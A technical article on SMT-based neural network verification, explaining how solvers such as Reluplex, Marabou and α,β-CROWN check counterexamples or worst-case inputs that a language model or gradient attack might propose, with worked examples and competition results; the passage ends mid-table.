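# SMT-based neural network verification as a check on worst-case inputs proposed by language models

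## What a solver can check about a proposed input

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves on every input in a set. Related research looks for single inputs that make a network go wrong. The two meet when one program proposes a bad input and another checks it. The proposer may be a random sampler, an attack that follows the network's gradient, or a language model. The checker may be a solver, which works through the network's arithmetic and either returns an input that breaks a stated rule or proves that no such input exists.

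How much computation a check takes depends on exactly what the proposer claims. Some claims need one run of the network, others need a proof that covers infinitely many inputs, and a few need something in between.

### Networks, regions and properties

A feed-forward network is a function from one list of numbers to another. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) builds it from layers. Each layer takes an input vector x and outputs g(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants and g is an activation function. This output is the next layer's input. A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When its input is positive, a ReLU is active and outputs the input unchanged. When its input is negative, it is inactive and outputs 0. At 0, both states give the same output.

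A network small enough to check by hand has one input, two ReLUs and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x)

For positive x the left-hand ReLU is active and f(x) = x. For negative x the right-hand one is active and f(x) = -x. The network therefore computes the absolute value of x. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced the solver of that name, use the same network as their running example. (They describe its output as always equal to its input, which is true only for x ≥ 0, the range they go on to query.)

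Most networks are harder to interpret from their weights. Bollig shows two networks with the same layout of two inputs and three ReLUs. One has weights of 1, -1 and 0 and computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and its function is hard to guess from them. It maps (3, 2) to 3.049 and (4, 9) to 9.026.

A property is a statement that every input in a given region produces an output of a given kind. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input number. For f, one property is that f(x) is below 1.2 for every x in [-1, 1]. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image whose pixels each differ by at most 8/255 from those of one photograph of a car, and the property might be that the network labels all of these images "car". A counterexample is an input inside the region whose output violates the property.

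### Adversarial inputs and gradient search

The car property is an instance of robustness, which researchers study because of adversarial inputs. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) defines a targeted adversarial example as an input close to a correctly classified one, to which the network gives a different label chosen by the attacker. If closeness means a limit on the largest change to any single input number, the allowed inputs form a box, and an adversarial input inside the box is a counterexample to robustness there.

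The standard way to look for one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights; PGD holds the weights still and takes the gradient with respect to the input. Each step is

new x = clip(x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x))

where ε is the step size and "clip" moves any number that has left the box back to its nearest limit. After many such steps the error is usually much higher than at the start.

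A gradient search may not find the highest output in a region. Suppose a search for a large output of f on the region [-0.5, 1] starts at -0.1. The gradient there points left, so the search moves to -0.5 and stops, with an output of 0.5. The input 1 gives an output of 1, but the search cannot reach it by small uphill steps because it would first have to go down to the dip at 0.

### From a network to a formula

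A solver needs the question written as a formula. Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, extends this to formulas that contain statements about numbers, which here are linear inequalities. In a typical SMT solver, one component makes the true-or-false choices and another tests whether the inequalities chosen so far have a common solution.

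The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 9* (2024) builds the formula for a network by combining the limits of the input region, the network's equations, and the negation of the property. For f and the limit of 1.2, the formula combines -1 ≤ x ≤ 1, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(-x), y = a + b, and y ≥ 1.2. Only the ReLUs are nonlinear, and Bollig writes each as a choice between two cases. For a = ReLU(x), either x ≤ 0 and a = 0, or x > 0 and a = x.

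If some values satisfy the whole formula, the solver answers SAT and returns them. If none do, it answers UNSAT. Because the formula contains the negated property, SAT means that a counterexample exists, and UNSAT means that the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same convention for the yearly contest between verification tools, where each specification file describes a counterexample.

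A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property, and complete if it can decide every query given enough time. Usage of "complete" varies. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a guarantee that every reported violation is real.

Many fast methods are sound but not complete. Bound propagation carries lower and upper limits through the layers to get a range that contains every possible output. The Pennsylvania lecture applies it to a network with two inputs and two outputs to prove that output 0 always exceeds output 1. With the inputs in [0, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.4], the method places output 0 between 0.6 and 1.4 and output 1 between -1 and 0.4, which proves the property. With the wider input ranges [0, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.7], the output ranges become 0.6 to 2.3 and -1.3 to 1.6. These overlap, so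 the method cannot prove the property, even though a little algebra shows that output 0 stays at least 0.2 above output 1. The method misses this because it bounds each output separately, which loses the information that both depend on the same inputs.

### "This input violates the property"

Suppose a proposer offers 0.9 as a counterexample to the property that f(x) stays below 1.2 on [-1, 1]. The first step is to check that 0.9 lies in this interval, which it does. The second is to run the network, which gives f(0.9) = 0.9. This is below 1.2, so 0.9 is not a counterexample. An output of 1.3 would have disproved the property.

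Checking whether a proposed input violates the property doesn't require a solver, because anyone can run the input through the network and look at the output. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) treats a violating input as an efficient proof of SAT for this reason. The check is the same wherever the input came from, so a language model that is wrong 99 times in 100 can still be useful, since each wrong suggestion takes only one run to reject.

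The competition's rules use the same check. The organisers generally do not know the right answer to a query in advance, so when two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. They test its input against the region with no tolerance, because even slightly wider limits might allow a counterexample that the original problem does not have. They ignore the tool's reported output and recompute it by running the network, though rounding can still change the result for an input very near the boundary.

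A candidate's failure to violate the limit does not show that the network is safe. If the limit were 0.95 instead of 1.2, the candidate's output of 0.9 would still be within it, but the property would be false because another input produces 0.97.

Further failed attempts to find a violating input add only limited evidence that none exists. If violating inputs make up one ten-thousandth of the region, 1,000 random samples will miss all of them about nine times in ten. A better proposer is more likely to find one, so a long run of failures by a strong attack is reasonable evidence that violations are rare or hard to find, though it may reflect the attack's limitations as much as the network's behavior.

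### "No input in this region violates it"

Bound propagation alone cannot rule out an output of 1.2 or more for f, because each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, which only limits the sum to between 0 and 2. The solver therefore splits on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, then f(x) = x, and an output of 1.2 or more would need x ≥ 1.2, which contradicts x ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, then f(x) = -x, and the output would need x ≤ -1.2, which contradicts x ≥ -1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, so the answer is UNSAT.

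The number of cases makes this slow. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, though in f two of them occur only at x = 0, and n ReLUs have up to 2^n. As Katz and colleagues point out, a solver that lists every combination is practical only for very small networks (the general problem is NP-complete). Better solvers split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary.

An UNSAT answer is also harder for an outsider to check, because there is no input to run. The solver can instead record a proof tree, which splits the problem into cases and ends each branch with a proof that its case is impossible. A checker then confirms that the splits cover every case and that the proof at each leaf is valid. These trees can become huge because their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal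 Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). With a proof, the outsider can trust a small checker instead of the verifier, which is a large program tuned for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues for verifying the checker rather than the verifier.

A language model's statement that a region is safe does not shorten the solver's proof. A list of useful case splits would reduce the search, but the solver would still have to refute each leaf separately.

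### "This is the worst input"

A worst-case input is the one that scores highest on some measure, which may be the network's output itself. Strong and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem. The first is to find the largest output in a region of inputs, for example how far a small error in each pixel could turn a car's steering wheel. The second is to find the smallest change to an input that causes a wrong output.

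A single query can test a proposed worst-case input. We run the network on the input to get its score s, then have the solver search the region for any input that scores more than s. If the claim is that 0.9 is the worst input for f, the query is whether some x in [-1, 1] has f(x) > 0.9. The answer is SAT, and the solver returns a higher-scoring input, which could be 1 or just 0.95, because the query doesn't require the maximum. If the claim is that 1 is a worst input, the query is whether some x in [-1, 1] has f(x) > 1. The same two cases as before give UNSAT, which confirms the claim, although 1 is not the only worst input because -1 scores just as high.

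Without a candidate, the solver has to find the maximum itself. One method is bisection, which starts with a lower and an upper limit on the maximum, then repeatedly queries whether the output can exceed the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the maximum. For f, with starting limits of 0 and 2, about 15 queries narrow the gap to less than the 0.0001 that Strong and colleagues used as their stopping point. If a proposer names the input 1, one run of the network and one query replace those 15. The saving could be considerable on a real network, where each query may take minutes or hours, but the last query, which returns UNSAT, is unavoidable.

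Strong and colleagues tested three exact methods on 785 optimisation problems over networks of up to 800 ReLUs, with two hours of computing time for each problem. Between them, the methods solved 522. The researchers also ran three gradient-based searches on the problems that involved finding a network's largest output. These searches typically finished within a second and often came close to the true maximum, but they sometimes fell well short of it, and it is impossible to tell from a search's result alone when this has happened.

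Carlini and colleagues had already paired a solver with an attack that proposed inputs. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 72 hidden neurons and tried to make it misclassify each of 10 images as each of the 9 other digits. In all 90 cases the attack proposed an adversarial image, and Reluplex then searched for one closer to the original. The search used the attack's distance as its starting upper limit, which reduced the number of slow solver calls. With distance measured as the largest change to any pixel, the search finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those 38, the attack's distance was within about 12% of the minimum on average, but in many of them the minimum was 30 or 40% smaller than the attack's result.

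The researchers explain that gradient descent had set off in the wrong direction and settled in a poor local minimum. When they first moved the image a small step towards the true optimum, gradient descent went on to find it, while random first steps made no significant difference. A better proposer might therefore help by supplying just a rough direction, provided it was right. In that experiment, though, the direction came from the solver's finished answer, which isn't available before the solver has run.

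Exact minimum distances also support claims that testing with attacks cannot. The same researchers trained a second network on adversarial inputs as a defence. On the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, the average minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This increase holds for every possible attack on those images.

When a solver can't compute the minimum adversarial distance exactly, a candidate can still give an upper bound. An adversarial image at distance 0.05 shows that the minimum is 0.05 or less. Sound but incomplete verifiers give a lower bound, a distance within which no adversarial image exists. If the two bounds were equal, they would give the exact minimum, but they usually differ. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found a significant gap between the best certified distance and the true minimum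 even on small digit classifiers, and the gap was larger for deeper networks.

### "The violation is in this part"

A language model can also propose a smaller region to search, or a set of ReLUs that are active at the violation, instead of a specific input. Either adds constraints to the query and leaves the solver fewer cases to split.

The property that f(x) stays below 0.95 on [-1, 1] is false, and a hint might place the violation in [0.5, 1]. Every x there is positive, so both ReLUs have a fixed state and f(x) = x. The solver then only has to find an x with 0.95 ≤ x ≤ 1. This is a linear program, a problem with only linear equations and inequalities. Bollig notes that networks without ReLUs lead to linear programs, which computers can solve in polynomial time. A network of any size also leads to one once every ReLU has a fixed state. A hint that fixes only some ReLUs can still help,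 because it narrows the limits on others and may settle their states without a split.

If the restricted query returns SAT, the solver has found a counterexample to the original property, which can be confirmed by running the network once on that input. If it returns UNSAT, the property is proved only for the part of the input region named in the hint. A hint of [-0.5, 0.5] would have returned UNSAT here, even though the property is false. The solver can then exclude that part and search the rest, so a wrong hint only wastes some time.

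Any proposed input contains such a hint, even when it fails as a counterexample. Running f on 0.9 shows that ReLU(x) is active and ReLU(-x) is inactive. A linear program can then maximise the output over all inputs in the region that share those states, and it returns 1. The proposed 0.9 was close to the worst input but not equal to it, and finding the worst input from there took little computation. In a larger network, the linear program would find the worst input only among those with the same ReLU states, and the other combinations would remain unchecked.

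A language model has no obvious way to predict the states of several hundred ReLUs inside another network, but it might be able to suggest inputs, such as unusual sensor readings or rewordings of a sentence that tend to confuse a classifier. Running the network once on a suggested input gives the state of every ReLU.

No published system appears to combine a language model and an SMT-based network verifier in exactly this way. The evidence comes from systems that use only one of the two, or that apply a similar pair to something else, such as a computer program or a mathematical conjecture. For each system, the question is which of these claims a language model can make well, and which a solver can settle, and at what size.

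## Reluplex and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, dedicated verification tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. That year, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to networks with ReLUs. They tested it on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together form a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Later solvers have replaced most of the algorithm's parts but, like Reluplex, alternate between linear reasoning and case splits.

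### Variables that may break their constraints

Katz and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), the small network from the previous section. They ask whether some input in [0, 1] gives an output in [0.5, 1]. This tests whether f(x) stays below 0.5 on [0, 1], which it does not.

Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. If p and q are the inputs of the two ReLUs and a and b are their outputs, the network becomes three linear equations and two ReLU constraints:

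p = x, q = -x, y = a + b

a = ReLU(p), b = ReLU(q)

The query adds the limits 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1. Everything except the two ReLU constraints is linear, so the simplex method can handle it.

The simplex method gives every variable a value and then corrects the values until all the equations and limits hold. Some variables are free to change, and the equations determine the rest. When a determined variable is outside its limits, the method swaps its role with that of a free variable that can change in the needed direction within its own limits. This swap is called a pivot. If there is no such free variable, the linear constraints contradict each other and the answer is UNSAT.

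The simplex method lets variables violate their bounds during the search. Reluplex extends it by also letting a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the value its input requires. It corrects the bound violations first, then repairs a violated ReLU by changing either its input or its output to match the other. A repair can push another variable out of bounds, and the solver then corrects that variable.

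On the example, the search takes five changes:

| Change | x | p | a | q | b | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ a + b |
| Raise a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a ≠ ReLU(p) |
| Raise p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q ≠ -x |
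| Lower q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is SAT, with the counterexample x = 0.5. The solver never had to assume that either ReLU was active or inactive.

Repairs can go on forever without leading to an answer. After raising a to 0.5, the solver could have repaired the broken ReLU by lowering a back to 0. That would have restored the mismatch y ≠ a + b, which the solver might have corrected by raising a again, and so on. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) points out that only a case split can break such a cycle. The 2017 implementation counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it when the count reaches five.

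### Tightened bounds and case splits

A split on one ReLU often determines the states of others. For example, one query in the previous section restricts x to [-1, 1] and requires y to be at least 1.2. If the solver assumes that the first ReLU is active, then p ≥ 0. Because p = x and q = -x, this means q ≤ 0, so the second ReLU is inactive and doesn't need its own split. The solver then reaches the contradiction already shown for positive x. The other case leads to a contradiction in the same way, so one split settles a query with four possible combinations of ReLU states.

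Reluplex derives bounds on variables throughout the search. Each equation expresses one variable in terms of others, so bounds on the others imply bounds on that variable. If the lower bound on a ReLU's input is positive, the ReLU must be active, and if the upper bound is negative, it must be inactive.

A contradiction can also let the solver undo several splits at once. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and finds that some variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit. If the contradiction follows from the fifth split, the last three are irrelevant, and the solver can undo them without trying their other cases. Katz and colleagues took this technique, conflict analysis, from earlier SAT and SMT solvers.

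### Why verification is NP-complete

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm.

Katz and colleagues prove that network verification is this hard by translating another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "X or Y or not Z", and the problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. In the translation, each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not Z" becomes 1 - Z. A clause with the three terms u, v and w becomes

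1 - ReLU(1 - u - v - w)

If all three terms are 0, this equals 1 - 1 = 0. If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause has the value 1. The network adds up the clause values, so with n clauses its output can reach n only if some choice makes them all true. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can be n would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, or close to it. If every input could be 0.5, the three terms of each clause would add up to 1.5 and every clause would count as true. The 2017 proof tried to exclude such inputs with an extra piece of network, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that this piece accepts every input between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes

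ReLU(0.5 - x) + ReLU(x - 0.5) - 0.5

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the same flaw slightly differently in an extended version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the other half of the proof, which has to show that every SAT answer has a certificate of reasonable length. The 2017 paper used the violating input itself as the certificate, but an input is a list of real numbers, and the paper gave no limit on how many digits they might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use the state of each ReLU, which takes one bit. Once the states are fixed, a linear program can check whether a violating input exists. This also means that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

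Verification is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange show that it is also NP-hard when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

### How fast the cases multiply

Each extra ReLU that needs a split can double the number of cases. At one millisecond per case, 20 ReLUs take about 17 minutes, 30 take 12 days and 40 take 35 years. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

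Reluplex needed far fewer splits than this on the collision-avoidance networks. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled the rest. For one property, the solver made 52,080 splits over 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network. The deepest chain of nested splits was 22 on average. A complete tree of that depth would contain about 4.2 million splits, but contradictions cut off most branches early.

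These savings depend on the size of the region. The researchers checked one network's robustness at five points, allowing each input number to change by at most δ. For the slowest point, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1. Making the region ten times as wide in each direction thus made the proof take over 2,000 times as long. In a wider region more ReLUs can take either state, so the solver has more of them to split on.

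### The ACAS Xu study

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design looked up the best action for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, its developers trained 45 networks to approximate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The action with the lowest score is the network's advice.

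Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a test of this kind says nothing certain about the inputs between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and searched for violations of each:

| Property | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 networks proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
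| 2. Same region: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50.1 |
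| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | not reported |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 violated | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex proved the property for 130 of the 171 network-property pairs, found a violation in 36 and timed out on 5. Property 7 was difficult partly because its region is so large, covering every angle and all distances from 0 to 60,760 feet.

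Nearly all the violations were of property 2, and they turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may recommend a turn even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 was stricter than the system needed, which a solver cannot detect. The violation of property 8 was a real error, because the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

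The researchers also compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit per query. Reluplex solved all eight, seven in under 10 seconds and the other in 93. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi solved three in a second each, but timed out whenever it had to split cases. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison measures how quickly the tools find a violating input but gives little evidence of how quickly they prove that none exists.

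The proofs also had a weakness because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. SMT solvers normally use exact fractions, but a large network can require millions of pivots, and exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and recomputed its equations from the original ones if the error exceeded one millionth, but the researchers acknowledge that these precautions do not guarantee soundness.

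These results all date from 2017. By 2023, verifiers had collectively settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries in the yearly competition's set, according to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023).

### Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, started as a new implementation of the same algorithm. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the changes since then. The solver now propagates bounds through the layers at every new search state, and it represents a split as a change to a variable's bounds instead of adding equations. In a test on 745 queries, the new version was at least twice as fast as an early one on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263.

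*Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) summarises the current procedure as a loop. The solver looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If there are none, the query is UNSAT. If it finds some, it checks them against the ReLU constraints. If they satisfy those too, the query is SAT. Otherwise, the solver splits the query into branches and repeats the process on each. A split query is UNSAT only when every branch is.

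A procedure called DeepSoI has replaced the Reluplex repairs as the default. Wu and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022, start from a relaxation: linear limits that enclose the true ReLU but also allow other outputs. For a ReLU with an input between -1 and 1, the relaxation allows any output up to 0.5 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0. The procedure measures the error of each ReLU as

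min(output - input, output)

which is zero only if the ReLU constraint holds. It then tries to bring the sum of these errors down to zero.

Minimising this sum directly is hard, but fixing a state for each ReLU makes it linear, so a linear program can minimise it. DeepSoI therefore searches randomly through combinations of states, usually moving to ones with a lower sum but sometimes to worse ones to escape local minima. If the sum reaches zero, the linear program's solution contains a counterexample and the search stops. If the search runs out of its allotted steps, Marabou makes a case split, giving priority to the ReLUs that affect the sum most.

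Wu and colleagues report that researchers also used Marabou to check whether neural networks that steer robots could get stuck in endless loops, and that it found loops where gradient-based searches had found none. Researchers later observed some of these loops on real robots.

### Learning from failed branches

A solver uses conflict analysis to decide how far to backtrack, and it can also reuse the reason for a contradiction in later branches. Suppose it has assumed states for eight ReLUs and reached a contradiction that depends on only two of those assumptions, that ReLU 2 is active and that ReLU 7 is inactive. It can then record the clause "ReLU 2 is inactive or ReLU 7 is active". In any later branch where ReLU 2 is active, the solver can infer from this clause that ReLU 7 is active too, without splitting on it. SAT solvers have recorded clauses this way since the 1990s.

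Duong and colleagues built NeuralSAT around this idea. It combines clause learning with bound propagation and sometimes restarts the search with a different order of splits, keeping the clauses it has learned. On 60 difficult queries for image classifiers, it solved 58 with restarts and 38 without them. Both versions learned clauses, so the test measures the benefit of restarts, not of clause learning.

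In a network with n ReLUs, a clause that involves c of them excludes 2^(n-c) of the 2^n combinations of states. In the largest network that Duong and colleagues tested, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved 16. A clause of that length excludes 2^62,448 combinations, or one in every 65,536, so the benefit comes from learning many clauses, particularly short ones.

*DeepCDCL* (2024) compares another clause-learning verifier with Marabou. On one robustness query for a network with two layers of 256 neurons, Marabou explored 179 search states and the new verifier explored 17. Across all 45 networks tested, the new verifier solved 47 more UNSAT queries than Marabou but only 2 more SAT queries, so learned clauses mainly help a solver finish a proof.

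*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) derives the clauses from proofs. When a branch fails, some combination of its linear equations contradicts the limits. In the earlier example with y ≥ 1.2, the equations of the active branch imply y - x = 0, but the limits y ≥ 1.2 and x ≤ 1 make y - x at least 0.2. PICID, which combines Marabou with a modern SAT solver, traces the limits used in the contradiction back to the splits that produced them and includes only those splits in the clause.

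An independent program can use the same proofs to check an UNSAT answer, which partly makes up for the floating-point arithmetic. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou had already produced proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. In tests by Isac and colleagues, over 99% of PICID's proofs passed an independent check. PICID gave one wrong answer, and its proof showed which steps might have caused the error.

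### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers often begin with convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and pooling layers, which condense the results into a smaller set of features. Fully connected layers then use these features to choose a label. *Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Reluplex only to the fully connected layers. The method runs an image through the earlier layers, stores its features and uses the solver to search a small box around them for values that produce a wrong label.

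If the solver finds such features, the framework must then construct an image that produces them. It works backwards through the pooling layer by lowering any stored value that is too large, then uses a linear program to find pixels that produce the resulting values. If the linear program has no solution, the framework discards the counterexample as spurious.

The researchers tested a classifier of handwritten digits. For one image of a 6, no counterexample existed when each feature could change by up to 0.2, but at 0.3 the solver found features that the network labels 5, and at 0.5 some that it labels 8. They generated 200 adversarial images for each of the digits 1, 3 and 6, and retrained the network on half of them. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 0% to 99.65%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.09 percentage points. The two halves came from the same three digits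 and the same method, so this is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

An UNSAT answer from this framework covers a box of features rather than a box of images. A small change to the pixels could move the features outside the box, so the answer does not prove that the classifier is robust around the original image. A SAT answer is not conclusive either. For example, the pooling step only lowers values, so it cannot reproduce a feature that has to be larger than in the original. The solver therefore only supplies a candidate, which is checked by running the reconstructed image through the whole network. Xu and colleagues report that the method is limited to fairly small networks, and theirs had a little over 4,000 ReLUs.

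### Where an outside proposer could enter

The simplest way to use a language model's candidate inputs would be to test them before the solver's full search, which would require no other change to the solver. NeuralSAT already runs two attacks at this stage, one based on random sampling and one on the gradient. If either finds a valid counterexample, NeuralSAT returns SAT at once. Otherwise it starts the full search.

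The 2017 running times give an idea of how much solver time a proposer could save. The completed ACAS Xu queries took about 244 hours in total, including about 34 hours for the 36 that returned SAT. A perfect proposer would have saved nearly all of those 34 hours but none of the other 210. For property 8, the solver took 11 hours to find a kind of error that simulations had already revealed. If one of the simulated inputs lay in the property's region, running the network once on that input would have given the same answer.

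A candidate that does not violate the property could still serve as a starting point. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero, but it could start with the values from a run of the network on the proposed input. Those values would satisfy all the equations and ReLU constraints and break only the limit on the output. If the candidate is close to a violation, a few repairs might be enough to reach one. Wu and colleagues did something similar for adversarial images when they used DeepSoI to improve on the distances found by AutoAttack, a strong attack program.

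The proposer could also supply ReLU states, which are the certificate in Sälzer and Lange's proof. DeepSoI could start its search from them even if some were wrong.

Failed candidates do not shorten the proof when the answer is UNSAT, as it was for 130 of the 171 pairs. A language model might suggest a clause that would rule out many branches, but the solver would have to prove the clause first, since a false clause could rule out a real counterexample. Suggestions about which ReLU to split on next are safer, because a bad choice can slow the solver but cannot make its answer wrong.

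## Gradient search before proof in the 2026 verification competition

NeuralSAT and several other leading verifiers use gradient search to look for inputs that violate a property before they try to prove it. The gradient search proposes inputs, as a language model would. The yearly verification competition counts the violations each tool finds separately from the properties it proves. These counts show roughly how many violations gradient search already finds and how many more a better proposer could find.

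### From attack to proof in α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that it usually begins a query by running projected gradient descent (PGD) from a large batch of candidate inputs. If this finds an input that violates the property, the tool reports it and stops.

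If the attack fails, α,β-CROWN tries bound propagation without any splits. Instead of giving each neuron a separate range, it encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z - l) / (u - l)

The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The tool adjusts α to make the final bound as tight as possible, and the α in its name refers to this number.

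The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) shows the benefit. For x in [-1, 1], the upper lines are

ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

ReLU(-x) ≤ -0.5x + 0.5

Adding the upper bounds on the two ReLUs cancels the x terms and leaves f(x) ≤ 1. This proves, without any splits, that f stays below 1.2, whereas separate ranges for the two ReLUs only limited the sum to 2.

In larger networks the lines are often too loose to settle the query. α,β-CROWN then turns to branch and bound, which divides the query into parts, bounds each part and divides again those that remain undecided. It can cut the input region in half along one input. In a smaller region more ReLUs have only one possible state, and the lines fit the others more closely. The simplest rule is to cut the widest input range, but Li and colleagues often prefer to multiply each range's width by the slope of the bound in that direction and cut where the product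 is largest. This avoids cutting a wide range that hardly affects the bound. The tool can also split on the state of a ReLU, and the β in its name refers to a method for including such splits in the bounds.

A graphics processor can compute bounds for tens of thousands of parts at once. α,β-CROWN runs a gradient search before the proof, and during the proof it also searches individual parts, because a violation may be easier to find in a small region than in a large one. If time runs out with some parts undecided, the answer is "unknown".

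Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, measured how much time an initial attack saves. They checked 512 images of handwritten digits for robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.1. Bound propagation alone took an average of 1.21 seconds per image. Running a gradient attack first reduced the average to 0.22 seconds, including 0.08 seconds for the attack. The attack found adversarial versions of 40% of the images. The saving is puzzling because, if every image had taken equally long, skipping bound propagation for 40% of them would have saved at most 40% of the time, but the average fell by over 80%. Either bound propagation was unusually slow on those images, or the two set-ups differed in some other way.

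### Rules and ranking

A benchmark in the competition is a set of related queries, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 queries. Tool developers vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and the rest go into a smaller extended track. The person who proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours.

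The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon machines. Each team chose one of three machines that cost about the same. Two had a graphics processor, and the third had 64 processor cores but no graphics processor. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the same graphics machine. The other three, including SuperSimple and SobolBox, ran on the 64-core machine.

A correct answer, whether a violation or a proof, earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150. A timeout carries no penalty. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. With 24 benchmarks, the highest possible total was 2,400.

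Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track, here for the first five tools and the two simple ones:

| Place | Tool | Score | Violations found | Properties proved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
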